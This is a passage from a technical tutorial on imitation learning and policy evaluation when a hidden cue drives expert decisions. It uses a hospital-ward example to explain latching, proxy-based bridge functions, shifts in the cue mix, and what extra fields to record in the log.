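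A cue may also matter only in some conditions. Jamshidi and colleagues consider driving data that omit the speed limit. A policy that copies the drivers would travel at an average speed, which may be too fast on winding roads and too slow on motorways. But in heavy traffic the speed limit does not affect how people drive, so the copy behaves as they do. A cautious user could restrict the copy to heavy traffic and leave other conditions to a human driver.

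All these tests depend on the diagram being correct, and the log cannot confirm that no arrow is missing.

### Learning a fixed cue from history

A long trajectory can reveal a fixed cue, as in the sorting method described earlier, and a policy can use that information while treatment is still under way. For example, a patient's response to the first few doses may reveal what the doctor saw on arrival. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies when an imitator that sees the history can eventually match an expert who knew the cue from the start.

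Simply giving a clone the history can make it worse. In the logs, past actions are good evidence about the cue, because the expert knew it when choosing them. In use, the past actions are the clone's own and contain no such information, but the clone still interprets them as the expert's. Its implied belief about the cue is proportional to

share of cases with cue u × product over past steps of [ b(a | s, u) × probability of the next state given s, a and u ].

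The correct belief leaves out b(a | s, u), the expert's probability of taking the action.

Suppose each patient on the ward keeps the same cue for several days, and a clone happens to treat a patient who then survives the first day. Treated patients survive a day with probability 0.9 if u = 1 and 0.6 if u = 0, so the odds that u = 1 rise from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. But the doctors were three times as likely to treat when u = 1, and the clone acts as if its own treatment were evidence of the same kind, which raises the odds to 4.5, or 82%. It therefore treats the patient the next day with probability 0.66 instead of 0.55. Each further treatment raises the mistaken odds again.

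Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. In one of their simulations, an expert knew which of five options was correct, while the learner received only noisy feedback after each choice. In some settings, the clone picked an option at random and repeated it for 2,000 steps, so it was right only a fifth of the time. Small changes in the noise level determined whether cloning worked or failed completely, which makes the problem hard to predict.

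Training by interaction keeps the learner from treating its own past actions as evidence about the cue the demonstrator saw. The learner acts, an expert states what they would have done in each resulting situation, and the learner trains on these answers. The new data include many cases where the learner's early choices were wrong and the expert recommends something else. Training on these cases leads the learner to infer the cue from the responses to its actions instead.

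Swamy and colleagues prove that this kind of training eventually matches the expert's average reward if the history reveals the cue and the learner can recover from early mistakes. The bound for cloning is weaker because it adds up the errors from every step, and they show that cloning does as badly as this bound allows on some problems.

In a test where a simulated animal had to run at a hidden target speed, adding the last five steps of history reduced the clone's score. The scores of learners trained interactively did not drop sharply, and with enough time the history helped them predict the expert's actions.

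These conditions are hard to meet in a hospital. A patient who dies on the first day cannot benefit from what the policy learns later, and interactive training requires letting an unfinished policy make decisions, at least in a simulator. History also helps little when the cue is drawn anew at each step, which is the case that most of the bounds for sequences cover.

### Using two imperfect records of the cue

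*Proxy methods* need two kinds of variables that are related to the cue but do not measure it exactly. An action proxy, Z, may influence the demonstrator's decision but does not directly affect the outcome. A reward proxy, W, may be related to the outcome, but neither the action nor Z affects W. Z and W must also be unrelated to each other once the cue is known.

Suppose the ward's log also includes a referral letter marked urgent or routine (Z), and a note of a nurse's concern that the doctors do not see (W). The letter is urgent for 75% of patients with u = 1 and 25% of the rest. The nurse is concerned about 80% and 20%, respectively. Among treated patients, the log would show:

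| Referral letter | Nurse concerned | Survival with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 74% | 0.87 |
| Routine | 50% | 0.75 |

The analyst looks for two numbers, one for patients with nurse concern and one for the others, whose weighted averages reproduce the survival rates in both rows:

0.74 × q₁ + 0.26 × q₀ = 0.87

0.50 × q₁ + 0.50 × q₀ = 0.75

The solution is q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0.5. These values form a *bridge function*, which converts the nurse's notes into survival under treatment. They are not survival rates themselves and can exceed 1 in other cases.

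Half of all patients have a note of concern, so the value of treating everyone is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, which is correct. Among patients the doctors left untreated, 35% have a note, so treating them would give 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675. This is the value of overriding the doctors, and calculating it requires neither a trial nor an assumed Λ. Wang and colleagues use this approach to learn super policies.

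The method works only if the proxies vary enough with the cue, a requirement called *completeness*. Formally, if a function g of the cue averages to zero for every value of Z, given the state and action, then g must be zero. A similar condition links Z and W. If the referral letter were unrelated to the cue, both rows of the table would be the same, and infinitely many pairs of numbers would fit. A letter with two possible values also cannot distinguish all three values of a three-valued cue.

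Even when completeness holds, weak proxies make the answer unstable. In the example, the difference between q₁ and q₀ is the difference in survival, 0.12, divided by the difference in nurse concern, 0.24. If the difference in nurse concern were 0.024, an error of 0.01 in the difference in survival would change the result by about 0.42. The analyst also has to argue from knowledge of the ward that the letter has no other connection with survival. If urgent letters also led to better nursing care, for example, the method would give the wrong answer.

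Recorded states and actions can sometimes serve as proxies for the unrecorded information. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders*, consider an app that advises people with diabetes when to inject insulin. The records omit meals and exercise, which affect both injections and blood glucose. If such events are independent from one step to the next, one can calculate a policy's value from a model of how they generate the recorded states and actions. Bennett and colleagues assume this model is known, but finding it is difficult.

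Evidence from practice is limited. In the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a proxy-based method earned 65% more reward under confounding, but they tested it on simulated problems they designed themselves.

### When the mix of hidden cues changes

A hidden cue may be more common in the logs than in the setting where the policy will be used. Suppose the share of the ward's patients with u = 1 falls from 50% to 10%, and the doctors respond to the cue as before.

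| Policy | Survival at 50% | Survival at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the doctors | 0.8125 | 0.8225 |
| Treat everyone | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Treat no one | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Following the doctors remains about as good as before because they can see the cue, but it is no longer the best policy. Most of the patients they now intend to treat have u = 0, and overriding that intention would raise these patients' survival from 0.675 to 0.80. A super policy learned from the old log would not override it.

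A change in the mix also affects Tennenholtz and colleagues' learner, which has the cue when deployed but not in the expert data. On the original ward, two opposite rules fitted such data because the two kinds of patient were equally common. If the mix in the logs is unknown, the same ambiguity can arise with unequal groups. For example, if experts treated 30% of patients, it may be that 30% had u = 1 and the experts treated exactly those patients, or that 30% had u = 0 and they treated exactly those.

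Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the cue does not affect how states change, two expert policies can be impossible to distinguish even when one is the best possible and the other the worst. If the cue instead affects how states change but not the reward, any policy that reproduces the experts' frequencies of states and actions is optimal, as long as the logs include every kind of case that will occur.

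In a simulated recommendation service, a learner trained to imitate 100 expert trajectories performed optimally when the users resembled those in the data. Its performance fell as the mix of users changed. When the mix was reversed, the learned policy performed catastrophically, although it still appeared optimal by the standard used in training.

The problem is manageable if the learner receives rewards during use, but a hospital with only old logs has no such feedback. Tennenholtz and colleagues reweight logged trajectories to resemble what the learner is encountering, while also training the learner to maximize the actual reward. They prove that this converges to an optimal policy. In four simulated care tasks, such as feeding and dressing a patient, expert data helped even without reweighting, and reweighting improved results in several of the tasks.

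### What to add to the log

Many of these difficulties are easier to prevent than to correct. The table lists additions to the ward's log and what an analyst could learn from each.

| Addition | What it would identify | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A score for the bedside cue | The value of policies that use the cue | The score captures everything in the cue that affects both decision and outcome |
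| The intended action, separate from the action taken | The value of following each intention, and of overriding it where overrides are random | Doctors state the intention before they see any advice |
| The doctor's name and the reason for the assignment | Differences in skill, and whose cases to automate | Assignment is random once the log is taken into account |
| Two separate signs of the cue | The value of any policy, through a bridge function | The signs meet the proxy conditions, including completeness |
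| Coin tosses in cases where the doctor is undecided | The effect of treatment in those cases | The log marks which decisions were random |
| A patient identifier and the time of each step | Cues that stay fixed, through their effects over time | Trajectories are long enough to reveal the cue |

Recording the cue would help most. A policy that treated only patients with u = 1 would give a survival rate of 0.90, compared with the doctors' 0.8125. An imperfect record could also help. If the nurse's note from the earlier example were available before the decision, treating only the patients with a note of concern would give 0.83.

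An imperfect record does not remove all the bias, however. Even with the nurse's note in the log, the ordinary estimate for that policy would be biased, at 0.873, because the doctors know something the note does not capture. The analyst would still need bounds or a second proxy.

The timing of each entry also matters, because doctors who score the cue after deciding may adjust the score to justify their decision, and hindsight may influence them if they already know the outcome. Romero-Brufau and colleagues' worry score avoids much of this problem because nurses enter it at the start of each shift. To record intentions, the software should save the doctor's choice before it displays a recommendation, and keep that entry unchanged even if the doctor later accepts the recommendation.
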